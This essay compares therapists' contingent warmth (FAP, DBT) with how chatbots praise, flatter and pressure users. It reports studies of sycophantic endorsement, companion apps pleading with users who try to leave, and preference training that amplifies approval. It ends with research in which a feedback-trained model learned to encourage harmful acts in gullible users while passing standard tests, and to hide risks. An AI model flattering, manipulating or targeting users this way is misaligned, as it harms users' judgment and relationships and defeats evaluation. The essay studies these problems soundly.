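Even if the reinforcing response changed these clients' behavior, it may not have worked as a reward. A therapist who warmly says, "That was much clearer," gives the client something pleasant but also tells the client which behavior she had in mind. That information could produce the change without the warmth, just as a tennis coach can improve a player's serve by saying "Yes, that one" in a bored voice.

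None of these studies separates the effect of warmth itself from the effect of the information it conveys, and the dispute over verbal conditioning suggests that they should. If people change only once they have noticed what the approval is for, some of its effect probably comes from the information. A therapist could then get part of the benefit by saying plainly what worked, without rationing her warmth. This would be much easier to defend to clients who feel that therapists manipulated them.

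The information might not be enough if the behavior frightens the client, who may know exactly what to do and still not do it. Lizarazo's clients presumably knew what they were practicing in the first phase, although knowing the general goal is different from hearing that one has just met it.

Clients' expectations may also explain the results. Clients in the FAP studies helped choose their target behaviors and counted them on a card that the therapist checked every week. When the therapist began to show obvious pleasure at one kind of behavior, a client could easily have counted it more generously. Session recordings partly address this problem because observers do the counting, but they can't show whether Melissa really flirted less at parties.

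FAP itself may also improve the working relationship. In a study included in the review by Kanter and colleagues, Maitland and Gaynor (2016) alternated FAP sessions with supportive listening sessions for 13 students who had trouble with intimacy. The students rated their relationship with the therapist higher after FAP sessions. This is mild evidence that clients don't experience contingent responding as cold, at least when the therapist mostly reinforces. It also makes the relationship harder to rule out as an explanation. If reinforcing improvements makes a client trust her therapist more, that trust could be helping her.

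A large smoking trial shows how such explanations can mislead. Gifford and colleagues (2011) gave 290 heavy smokers either bupropion alone or bupropion with therapy that combined FAP with acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to tolerate unpleasant feelings. A year later, 32% of the therapy group had quit, compared with 18% of those given only the drug. A good relationship with the therapist seemed to account for part of the difference. But once the researchers also took into account how far people had learned to accept cravings and other discomfort, the relationship no longer helped explain the difference.

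### Larger studies

The first randomized trial of FAP by itself included 22 students who feared intimacy and had at least one psychiatric diagnosis. Half received six sessions of FAP, and the rest had six weekly 15-minute supportive check-ins. Fear of intimacy fell much more with FAP, by 0.92 of a standard deviation. But one therapist, who was also the first author, treated everyone. The FAP group also had far more of his time, so the check-ins were a weak comparison for a full session of any therapy.

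In a tougher comparison, Kohlenberg and colleagues (2002) had four experienced therapists treat depressed clients with cognitive therapy, then trained them to add FAP and gave them new clients. Depression improved somewhat more with FAP, but most differences were not statistically significant. Satisfaction with relationships improved clearly with FAP and hardly at all without it. This makes sense, because the therapists were responding to clients' relationship behaviors. The researchers did not randomize the clients, and the therapists had just been trained in a method they may have been excited about.

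If contingent responding is what helps, therapists who do it more skillfully should get better results. Three small trials of training in functional analytic psychotherapy all found improvements in therapists' skills, but none followed the therapists' clients. In one trial, independent raters scored every trainee's recorded sessions below the threshold for competence even after the course.

*Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials and single-case designs* (López-Pinar, Galán-Doña and colleagues, 2025) combined 70 studies of functional analytic psychotherapy (FAP) and provides the most recent overall estimate of its effects. In the single-case studies, clients improved significantly on their own target behaviors, such as expressing needs instead of avoiding conflict. In the group studies, FAP did better than control conditions on depression and anxiety. Anger, mindfulness and the tendency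 to avoid unpleasant feelings did not change significantly.

The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Meta-Analysis Finds Support for the Clinical Efficacy of Functional Analytic Psychotherapy*, a summary by the same researchers, counts 45 single-case studies and 16 randomized trials, three times as many trials as in earlier reviews. The researchers rated almost all of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Participants knew which treatment they were getting and mostly reported their own results, and many articles left out details of the method. The researchers think better of the single-case studies, many of which used two independent observers to count behavior in the session.

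The missing result on anger is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply FAP's evidence to DBT, where therapists often have to respond to angry escalation. A randomized trial of FAP also tests all five rules together, along with the effect of an hour a week with an attentive person. Sixteen such trials can show that FAP helps, but they provide less evidence about reinforcement than Lizarazo's study of three clients.

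Most of this research also comes from people with a stake in FAP. Tsai, who helped create the therapy, is an author of the meta-analysis. Jonathan Kanter led the 2017 review and was a therapist in the 2013 study, and the researchers in the Colombian and second Brazilian studies treated their own clients. They have been fairly candid: they published their dropouts, and their review concludes that FAP does not yet have enough support as a treatment for any specific disorder. But therapists who believe in a method may use it more energetically, and energy was one of the things that changed between phases.

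### Evidence from DBT

Research on DBT has mostly measured how clients and therapists see each other, which is less direct than coding how clients behave after a therapist responds to them. In *Patient–Therapist Ratings and Relationship to Progress in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (1992), Shearin and Linehan had four clients and their therapists rate one another every week for seven months. Suicidal behavior was lower when therapists balanced acceptance with pressure to change than when they relied on either alone. It was also lower when therapists saw their clients less judgmentally. Four pairs is a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that warmth needs to come with demands.

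*Treatment Differences in the Therapeutic Relationship and Introject* (Bedics et al., 2012) reports on a trial in which 101 women with borderline personality disorder received either DBT or therapy from experts in other approaches. DBT clients came to treat themselves more kindly. Clients' ratings of the therapeutic relationship did not predict results across both treatments, but within DBT, clients who saw their therapists as affirming and protective reported less self-injury.

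It is tempting to read this as evidence that contingent warmth works. In the other therapies, an affirming therapist might be affirming whatever the client did, while in DBT the affirmation would tend to follow progress. But a DBT therapist is supposed to be warmer when the client does better. If she follows the treatment, clients who harm themselves less will receive more warmth and rate her as more affirming, even if her warmth has no effect on them at all. **The more contingent the therapist is, the less a correlation between warmth and improvement can show.**

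The same problem affects Truax's analysis of Rogers, and it would affect any study that only observes therapists. Testing whether warmth in one week predicts less self-harm the next would help establish the order of events, but it wouldn't rule out that a client's steady recovery led to both the therapist's greater warmth and the later drop in self-harm.

The results of DBT as a whole are also weak evidence that warmth changes behavior, because the therapist's warmth is only one part of the treatment. The FAP studies don't show whether warmth reduces self-harm. Landes and colleagues excluded anyone at imminent risk of suicide, and their study targeted behaviors such as starting conversations. Warmth that is strong enough to encourage someone to start conversations might do little to reduce self-harm, because self-harm brings its own relief.

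### The missing trial

No study described here tests the effect of making warmth contingent on the client's behavior while holding everything else constant. The trial with methadone patients came close to doing this for vouchers. An equivalent trial of warmth would give two groups of clients equally warm therapists, but make the warmth depend on behavior in only one group.

It would be hard to do this with whole sessions. A therapist in the comparison group would have to respond to a painful disclosure no more warmly than to a remark about parking, which would be unkind and feel strange to both people. It would also not represent ordinary noncontingent care, since even Rogers was warmer at some moments than at others.

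Researchers could start with a smaller test, using the messages that DBT therapists send between sessions. Clients would log each time they used a skill, and one group would get a warm message immediately afterwards. Each client in a second group would be paired with someone in the first and get the same messages at the same times, regardless of what they had just done. A third group would get a plain confirmation ("Yes, that counts") as soon as they logged a skill, to separate the effect of warmth from that of information. All three groups would otherwise get the same therapy and keep their access to help in a crisis.

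This would need many more people than the FAP studies had. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, about as large as DBT's overall advantage on self-harm, would take 64 people per group. Making a few messages contingent on behavior is only a small part of DBT, so its effect is probably smaller. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 178 people per group to detect.

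The researchers would also need a measure of skill use other than the client's log. The warm messages would follow reports of using skills, so they might reinforce reporting rather than skill use, and a client could fill her log with skills she had barely tried. Interviewers who didn't know which group she was in could ask what she did on her last three bad evenings.

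## What chatbots' warmth and praise depend on now

A developer could run the missing trial of contingent warmth far more easily than a clinic could, because software can control exactly when each user gets a warm message. The first question, though, is whether people respond at all to warmth they know comes from a machine.

### Whether warmth from a machine reinforces anything

People treat computers socially even when they say they don't. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, summarize experiments from the 1990s in which people returned the politeness of very simple computers and favored computers on their own team, while denying that computers deserved such treatment. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, cite old and recent research showing that a machine's praise affects people's mood and trust even when they recognize it as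 insincere.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 801 American adults to imagine themselves in a quarrel in which, according to Reddit users, they were in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. An AI model had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants trusted the writer more and rated the reply more highly. Approval made participants feel more in the right, by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and what they had been told about the author made no significant difference to this effect.

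In a parallel experiment with 804 people, the researchers also made the tone of the reply either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Approval changed people's judgment, but tone had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This fits the suspicion, raised by studies of functional analytic psychotherapy, that some of the effect of a therapist's warm response comes from the information in it. But one reply about an imaginary quarrel is a weak test of warmth.

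When people discuss their own lives, they respond to emotional support as well as information. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) first asked 228 people what support they would want on a personal problem. These participants valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations). Another 391 people then discussed such a problem with one of two chatbots. One was sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of merit, and the other laid out several perspectives without taking sides. People rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher on making them feel validated and 0.54 higher on emotional support, which the first group had wanted mainly from other people.

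However, these ratings don't show that the approval changed how often people did anything. The closest evidence is about chatbot use. When 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

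So approval from a chatbot probably reinforces returning to it. None of these experiments tested whether making praise depend on some other behavior, such as calmly asking a partner for help, leads people to do it more often. A developer who wanted to use praise that way would be relying on the evidence about therapists, which is thin.

### Approval that varies little with conduct

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%. The researchers then used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the poster behaved badly in every case, but the models endorsed the behavior in 51% of the posts. The models also endorsed 47% of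 the actions in a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The difference in approval rates between ordinary advice questions and the posts about bad behavior gives a rough estimate of contingency, ΔP ≈ 0.87 − 0.51 = 0.36. Approval therefore depends on conduct to some extent, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. More worryingly, someone who behaves badly and asks a chatbot about it gets approval about half the time (0.51), which is an intermittent schedule. If the approval reinforces the behavior at all, this kind of schedule makes the behavior last.

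A fairer comparison keeps the quarrel the same and changes only who is asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek 1,000 quarrels, each told once by the person Reddit readers had sided with and once by the other party. Through the programming interface that developers use, DeepSeek told both parties they were not at fault in 82% of the quarrels. It therefore cleared the party at fault at least 82% of the time, and because it could clear the other party at most 100% of the time, ΔP for being in the right was at most 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. In DeepSeek's consumer app, it cleared both parties in 43% of the quarrels, so ΔP was at most 0.57.

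DeepSeek was the exception. ChatGPT cleared both parties more often in its consumer app than through the programming interface, by 24 percentage points. Klem and Peters also measured three other kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's view, softening criticism, and accepting the user's account of the situation. Averaged over all four kinds, the consumer versions of three of the four models were more sycophantic:

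| Model | Consumer app | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82% | 64% |
| Claude | 64% | 45% |
| Gemini | 57% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 68% |

Nearly all research on sycophancy uses the programming interface, so it may understate how much sycophancy the public gets. It may also overstate sycophancy, because softened criticism can be good manners and Reddit readers can be wrong about who was right.

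Rates in everyday use can be much lower. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude would push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the user's ideas. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was judging its own model, and most of these users had probably done nothing wrong, so the 9% is compatible with the 51%.

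A DBT therapist tries to keep her regard for a client constant without approving of everything he does. If he shouts at her, she still cares about him and can say that his anger made sense without endorsing the shouting, whereas a sycophantic chatbot's reply would endorse the shouting too.

### What it does to users

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of such approval on 800 people who each discussed a real past quarrel with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed their behavior about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of it. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, by about one point out of seven, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. When participants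 in the experiments with imaginary quarrels wrote a letter to the other party, 50% apologized or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

Because the comparison chatbot disapproved, these differences may partly show that disapproval makes people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as their comparison. In an additional study of 1,099 people, they found that after one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person, and no less likely to consider that person's perspective, than people who had talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that avoids taking sides may therefore not be much better than a sycophantic one at getting someone to apologize.

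Effects on relationships took longer to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, mostly about questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, against 0.56 in the neutral group). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family.

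These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation for both satisfaction and advice-seeking, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter. The pattern still makes sense in terms of reinforcement. The chatbot is sympathetic every time, with almost no effort from the user, while a friend is sometimes distracted or critical. After a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

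### How training on preferences produces it

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters, or sometimes ordinary users, see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores higher.

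A small preference for approval can grow a great deal in this process. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r is the score of each reply. Suppose that, when two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the approving one 55 times in 100. The difference in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In a common form of training, the odds of giving the higher-scoring reply rise by a factor of e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that holds the chatbot close to its earlier behavior. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A chatbot that used to approve half the time now approves 88% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split.

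Real raters do seem to prefer sycophantic replies. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by many of the same researchers, examined preference datasets that developers use for training and found that they implicitly reward such replies.

Users are therefore training chatbots much as clients train therapists. The client who became friendly when her therapist stopped asking about self-harm was rewarding the therapist for avoiding the subject, and a user who clicks "thumbs up" on a flattering reply rewards the chatbot for flattery. The therapist's team meets weekly and may notice the problem, but the rater sees only the chatbot's reply and never learns what the user did next, such as whether she apologized to her sister.

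Constant approval comforts the user and serves the developer's interest in return visits. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have had little incentive to reduce it. When a user describes a quarrel, approval probably benefits the other person least, since that person takes no part in the conversation.

### Praise that nobody planned

Chatbots also praise some things more than others, though no one listed what they should praise. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) studied this by telling models what a user intended to do. When he wrote that he was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden, GPT-4o began its reply with "That's great!" When he named Donald Trump instead, it called campaigning "a significant decision". Those were single replies, so Peterson also systematically tested six models that were current in June 2024 and are now long out of date. He scored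 each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1).

In the first test, users said they were going to support or oppose various news outlets. The models seemed to favor left-leaning outlets, but most of this preference disappeared once Peterson accounted for how trustworthy each outlet was. Two models, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, still showed some preference for the left. The models also differed greatly in how often they praised or criticized the users' statements. GPT-3.5 did so for 88% of them, and Claude 3 Sonnet for only 35%.

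The second test used 2,016 statements of intention based on 108 actions, such as helping coworkers or lying to a partner, and their opposites. Peterson subtracted the score for each action's opposite from the score for the action, which is close to a ΔP for praise. The differences agreed well with moral ratings from 234 people, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the model. The models were much more likely to congratulate a user who announced a kind plan than one who announced a cruel one.

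This praise was contingent, mostly on things that people approve of, but it came when users announced a plan, before they had acted on it. A user who says "I've decided to go on a diet" is congratulated immediately, whether or not they follow through. If the praise reinforces anything, it probably reinforces announcing plans. DBT therapists worry about the same problem with clients who pleasantly agree to every assignment but do few of them.

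Peterson presumed that the pattern came from training on human feedback but did not test this. If he was right, the models learned their raters' sense of what deserves congratulation, and the developers may not have known what that sense was until someone measured it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured whether praise follows the quality of what the user has done, which is closer to what a therapist needs. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash on conversations in which invented users offered answers to problems in mathematics, chemistry and economics, opinions on moral questions, and profound-sounding nonsense. For each conversation, they estimated how much praise was warranted, given the quality of the contribution and the user's supposed ability. For example, they considered congratulations for simple arithmetic excessive for an engineer but not for a five-year-old.

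The models' praise depended only weakly on what was warranted. In the tenth of conversations that deserved the least praise, GPT-5.4 gave more than was warranted on the researchers' scale (0.43 against 0.04). In the tenth that deserved the most, it gave much less than was warranted (1.87 against 8.12). Its praise therefore rose by about (1.87 − 0.43) / (8.12 − 0.04) = 0.18 points for each extra point warranted.

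Excessive praise depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of chemistry conversations and 42% of those about moral reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54% of the moral reasoning conversations. In one example, a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," and Claude called the tension between two of its words "genuinely interesting". Chemistry answers are right or wrong, so there is a clear basis for praise. Moral opinions and personal plans are much harder to judge, and people bring both to therapy.

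A therapist who is shaping a behavior also adjusts her praise to the person, so she may be delighted when one client completes two days of a diary but not when another does. Only some of the models adjusted their praise in a similar way, and mostly in subjects with right answers. In those subjects, Claude praised about 68% of the least able users and 51% of the most able, while GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% at every level of ability. On moral questions and nonsense, users' ability made little difference to how often any of the models praised them.

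How much praise someone has earned is partly a matter of taste. When two experienced schoolteachers judged some of the same replies, they agreed only moderately with the researchers (average kappa of 0.45). But the gap between moral reasoning and chemistry is too wide for a slightly different standard to explain. The researchers did not test what excessive praise does to users.

Nobody seems to have planned this pattern, so it is hard to say whom it serves. Developers may benefit if praise makes their products more pleasant. Users lose some useful information, because they learn little about their own moral arguments from a model that calls most such arguments nuanced.

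### Warmth when the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer characters that act as friends or partners, and their companies make money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how these characters respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times in each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now," and the researchers recorded the companion's reply.

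In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used it.

The researchers then tested most of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, using their own chatbot. After 15 minutes of conversation, each participant sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could then leave or keep chatting.

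| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressuring replies in the apps | Average time spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
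| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because they enjoyed it. People who got the hint stayed because they were curious. Those who answered the other pressuring replies were more often polite than hostile, although anger also led people to write more. Of those who kept writing after a pressuring reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require much of a relationship.

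The researchers recorded only replies to goodbyes, so they measured only one of the two probabilities in ΔP, that of a plea given a goodbye. The other, the probability of a plea when the user isn't leaving, must be close to zero, since "Please don't leave" would then make little sense. ΔP is therefore about 0.37 on average for the five apps and nearly 0.6 for PolyBuzz and Talkie. These pleas, which depend on the user trying to leave, are probably the most contingent warmth in any of these products.

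Nobody knows how this affects users over time, because the experiments covered only the minutes after one goodbye. The plea is a consequence of saying goodbye, so it could make goodbyes more or less common. A lonely user who likes being begged to stay might threaten to leave more often, as Nina threatened to quit therapy when threats brought long, kind phone calls. A user who finds the plea tiresome may learn to close the app without saying goodbye, and neither habit would be good practice for ending a conversation with a friend.

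The pleas help the company keep people on the app, at least in the short run. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to give up the app and to warn others about it. The hint had neither effect, and it kept people longest. A company that tested replies by time spent and complaints would therefore tend to choose the hint.

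The results do not prove that any company wrote these pleas or trained its chatbots to make them. Several of the apps host user-created characters, and one written as a jealous lover may cling for reasons unrelated to the company's business model. But companies choose which characters to promote and whether to leave such replies in place, and they sometimes write the words themselves. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed people who were deleting their accounts, which listed "the love that we shared" among the things they would lose.

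### Models that end the conversation

A few chatbots can end a conversation with a user. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer app in August 2025. It was meant for extreme cases, in which a user keeps being abusive or asking for seriously harmful material after the model has repeatedly tried to redirect the conversation. Anthropic said the main purpose was to protect the model, in case AI models have a welfare that abuse could damage.

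ΔP for this kind of withdrawal is positive because the withdrawal depends on persistent abuse, but very few users will ever encounter it. It is also mild, because the user can start a new chat immediately. The withdrawal would count as punishment if people became less abusive after losing a chat, but Anthropic did not give changing users' behavior as its reason. A DBT therapist who suspends treatment, by contrast, does so mainly to change the client's behavior.

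Anthropic also instructed the models not to end a chat when the user might be at risk of harming themselves or someone else. DBT therapists make a similar exception when they have become less warm toward a client.

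## How an AI system could shape a user on purpose

Suppose Adam shares a flat with his brother and sends him furious messages about money and dishes. He would like to ask for things calmly, so he signs up with a coaching chatbot that is warmer when he does. Its developer needs five things:

1. A target behavior, and someone who sets it. In DBT, client and therapist agree on targets before treatment starts. Adam might choose "Ask my brother for one thing a week without insulting him." A company choosing for him might prefer that he open the app every day.
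2. A way to detect the behavior. The software has to sort Adam's messages into calm requests, rants and everything else, with no face or voice to go by.
3. A policy for varying warmth. The chatbot might be enthusiastic about a calm draft and neutral about a rant, and expect more of Adam as he improves. Courtesy and help in danger stay the same whatever he writes.
4. A measure of change outside the chat. Adam could report each week what he asked for and how it went, and so could his brother.
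5. A stopping rule. The extra praise should taper off once Adam has asked calmly for several weeks. If he gets worse, or nothing changes after ten sessions, the chatbot should stop varying its warmth. A company that lives on subscriptions has a reason to leave this part out.

Developers can already classify messages and adjust a chatbot's tone, but they have a much harder time finding out what happens between Adam and his brother. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the warmth is helping.

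### Compton and Nagendran's proposal

Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, propose a design that covers much of this kind of shaping. They argue that people learn to apologize, disagree and confide from reactions that vary with how they do it, and that a chatbot that approves of everything gives them nothing to learn from. Compton and Nagendran worry about this most for adolescents.

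In one of Compton and Nagendran's examples, a user tells a chatbot, "You didn't do a good job on that." A sycophantic chatbot apologizes. A contingent one says it is open to improving but can't do much with such a vague complaint, and asks what went wrong. Both replies are polite, but only the second gives the user a reason to be more specific next time. Compton and Nagendran want the chatbot to stay warm toward the user while basing its praise and criticism on the user's behavior, much as DBT therapists separate their regard for a client from their tone.

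In this design, a language model proposes several replies, and a "social consequence model" predicts how each would affect the user, such as whether they would feel understood, become defensive or open up. The system then sends the reply with the best predicted effect, given the user's apparent goals. If Adam writes that his brother is a parasite, one candidate might be "He sounds awful," and another "You're fed up about the rent. What do you want to ask him for?" The first might score higher on empathy, and the second on leading Adam to make a request.

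To train the second model, developers would need more than raters' preferences between replies. Compton and Nagendran suggest simulated conversations, or transcripts of two people talking with data on how each affected the other. They also want developers to evaluate whole conversations, because a reply that looks kind by itself can leave the user more stuck ten messages later.

They therefore treat a conversation as a partially observable Markov process. The user's state consists of their trust, resistance, clarity and closeness, and each of the system's replies affects which state is likely to come next. The system can't see this state, so it must infer it from what the user writes.

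A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the system puts the chance that Adam is resistant at 30%. It expects a cool reply to leave a resistant user resistant 80% of the time, and to make a cooperative user resistant 30% of the time. After a cool reply, the chance that he is resistant is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

Adam then writes, "Fine, whatever." If resistant users write something like this 40% of the time and cooperative users 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

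(0.45 × 0.4) / (0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.77.

The system now has a reason to try a warmer reply. But if Adam writes "Fine, whatever" whenever he agrees with something, the estimate is wrong, and so are any decisions the system bases on it.

Compton and Nagendran have not built or tested such a system. They want researchers to measure how much chatbots' feedback depends on the user's behavior, check that it is proportionate to that behavior, and find out whether users get better at dealing with real people. They also call for safeguards for young people and human supervision in clinical uses. The risks they list include excessive criticism, mistaking another culture's way of talking for a fault, and users learning to please the model.

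The weakest point is that the system would infer the user's goals from the conversation, whereas a DBT therapist asks the client about them. If the system infers that Adam wants to win the argument, it may coach him to win it.

### Why myopic training misses the cooler reply

Myopic training rewards an AI only for the immediate result of each response, not for later effects on the user. An AI trained this way would not learn that a cooler reply can have better results later, even if the score measured what Adam wants well.

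Suppose the score is Adam's own rating of each session out of 10. He gives 7 when he rants and gets sympathy, 5 when he rants and gets a neutral reply, and 10 when he makes a calm request and gets help with it. With a chatbot that is always sympathetic, he makes a calm request in 20% of sessions and that share never rises, so the average score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6. With a chatbot that is cooler after rants, the chance of a calm request starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points a session until it reaches 90%.

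| Session | Chance of a calm request with the cooler chatbot | Score that session: cooler | Score that session: sympathetic | Total so far: cooler | Total so far: sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 7.5 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 8.0 | 7.6 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| 7 | 80% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| 8 | 90% | 9.5 | 7.6 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.5 | 7.6 | 81.0 | 76.0 |

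Over ten sessions, the cooler chatbot scores 81 and the sympathetic one 76. But myopic training compares only their immediate replies to a rant, where the sympathetic reply scores 7 and the cooler one 5, so it favors sympathy every time. More data would not help, because the comparison would still leave out the later sessions. Even a developer who counted seven sessions would end up with the sympathetic chatbot.

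The result also depends on whether Adam keeps coming back. If each cool reply to a rant carries a 5% chance that he quits for good, and missed sessions score zero, the cooler chatbot's expected total falls to about 71. Constant sympathy then scores higher even over a long horizon.

A developer can get around the problem by having clinicians score each reply on how much they think it will help later. The system can then learn to give a cooler reply when clinicians already believe it will help. But the training is still myopic, so it can't use Adam's later behavior to check whether they were right.

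### What a longer objective also rewards

Suppose a third chatbot spends two sessions telling Adam that his brother will never respect him and that nobody else understands him. This upsets Adam, and he rates both sessions 5. Then he stops seeing his friends, comes to rely on the chatbot, and rates each of the other eight sessions 10. His ratings total 90, so training on the ten-session score would favor this chatbot over the one that helped him.

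The developer wanted Adam to improve, but the objective also rewards the chatbot for turning him into someone who gives higher ratings. Scoring his behavior outside the chat would help, though a chatbot could stop Adam from insulting his brother by persuading him never to speak to his brother. Dan's bad communication with his wife became rarer in much the same way during functional analytic psychotherapy.

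*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first step and scores it −100, but afterward he likes the conspiracy material and scores each further step +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, influencing him breaks even after two steps and is ahead by 100 after three. An AI trained on Bob's reactions over three or more steps would therefore influence him, although the original Bob would never have wanted it.

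A developer has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and these five show most of the difficulty:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong for Adam |
|---|---|
| Adam at each moment | The chatbot gains by making him easier to please. |
| Adam at the end | The chatbot gains even more, because his early objections no longer count. |
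| Adam at the start | If he starts out thinking that contempt is honesty, the chatbot helps him go on thinking so. |
| Adam right now, with no credit for later | The chatbot can't pursue slow improvement, and may still flatter him. |
| Every version of Adam, each of whom must be at least as well off as with no chatbot | The chatbot may have to do nothing. |

None of the eight is satisfactory, because each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI can hardly help. A short horizon is also unsafe. For example, a recommender system trained on the next click favors clickbait, even though people later trust it less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

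A therapy chatbot may be worth having only because it influences people, and people help one another without having settled when such influence is acceptable. In DBT, the client chooses the goals at the start and can change them later, so the client's earlier and later wishes both count. This works only if the therapist hasn't also been shaping the client's view of the therapist.

### Training on users' feedback

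Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

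The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, and described those users in ways that made them sound gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage those users and to answer the rest properly. It showed nothing unusual on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

These therapy conversations were only one reply long, so myopic training was enough to produce the harm. In another setting, with two steps, users asked whether to try something risky, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the next reply higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It got higher ratings by changing what people did before they rated it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons made things worse.

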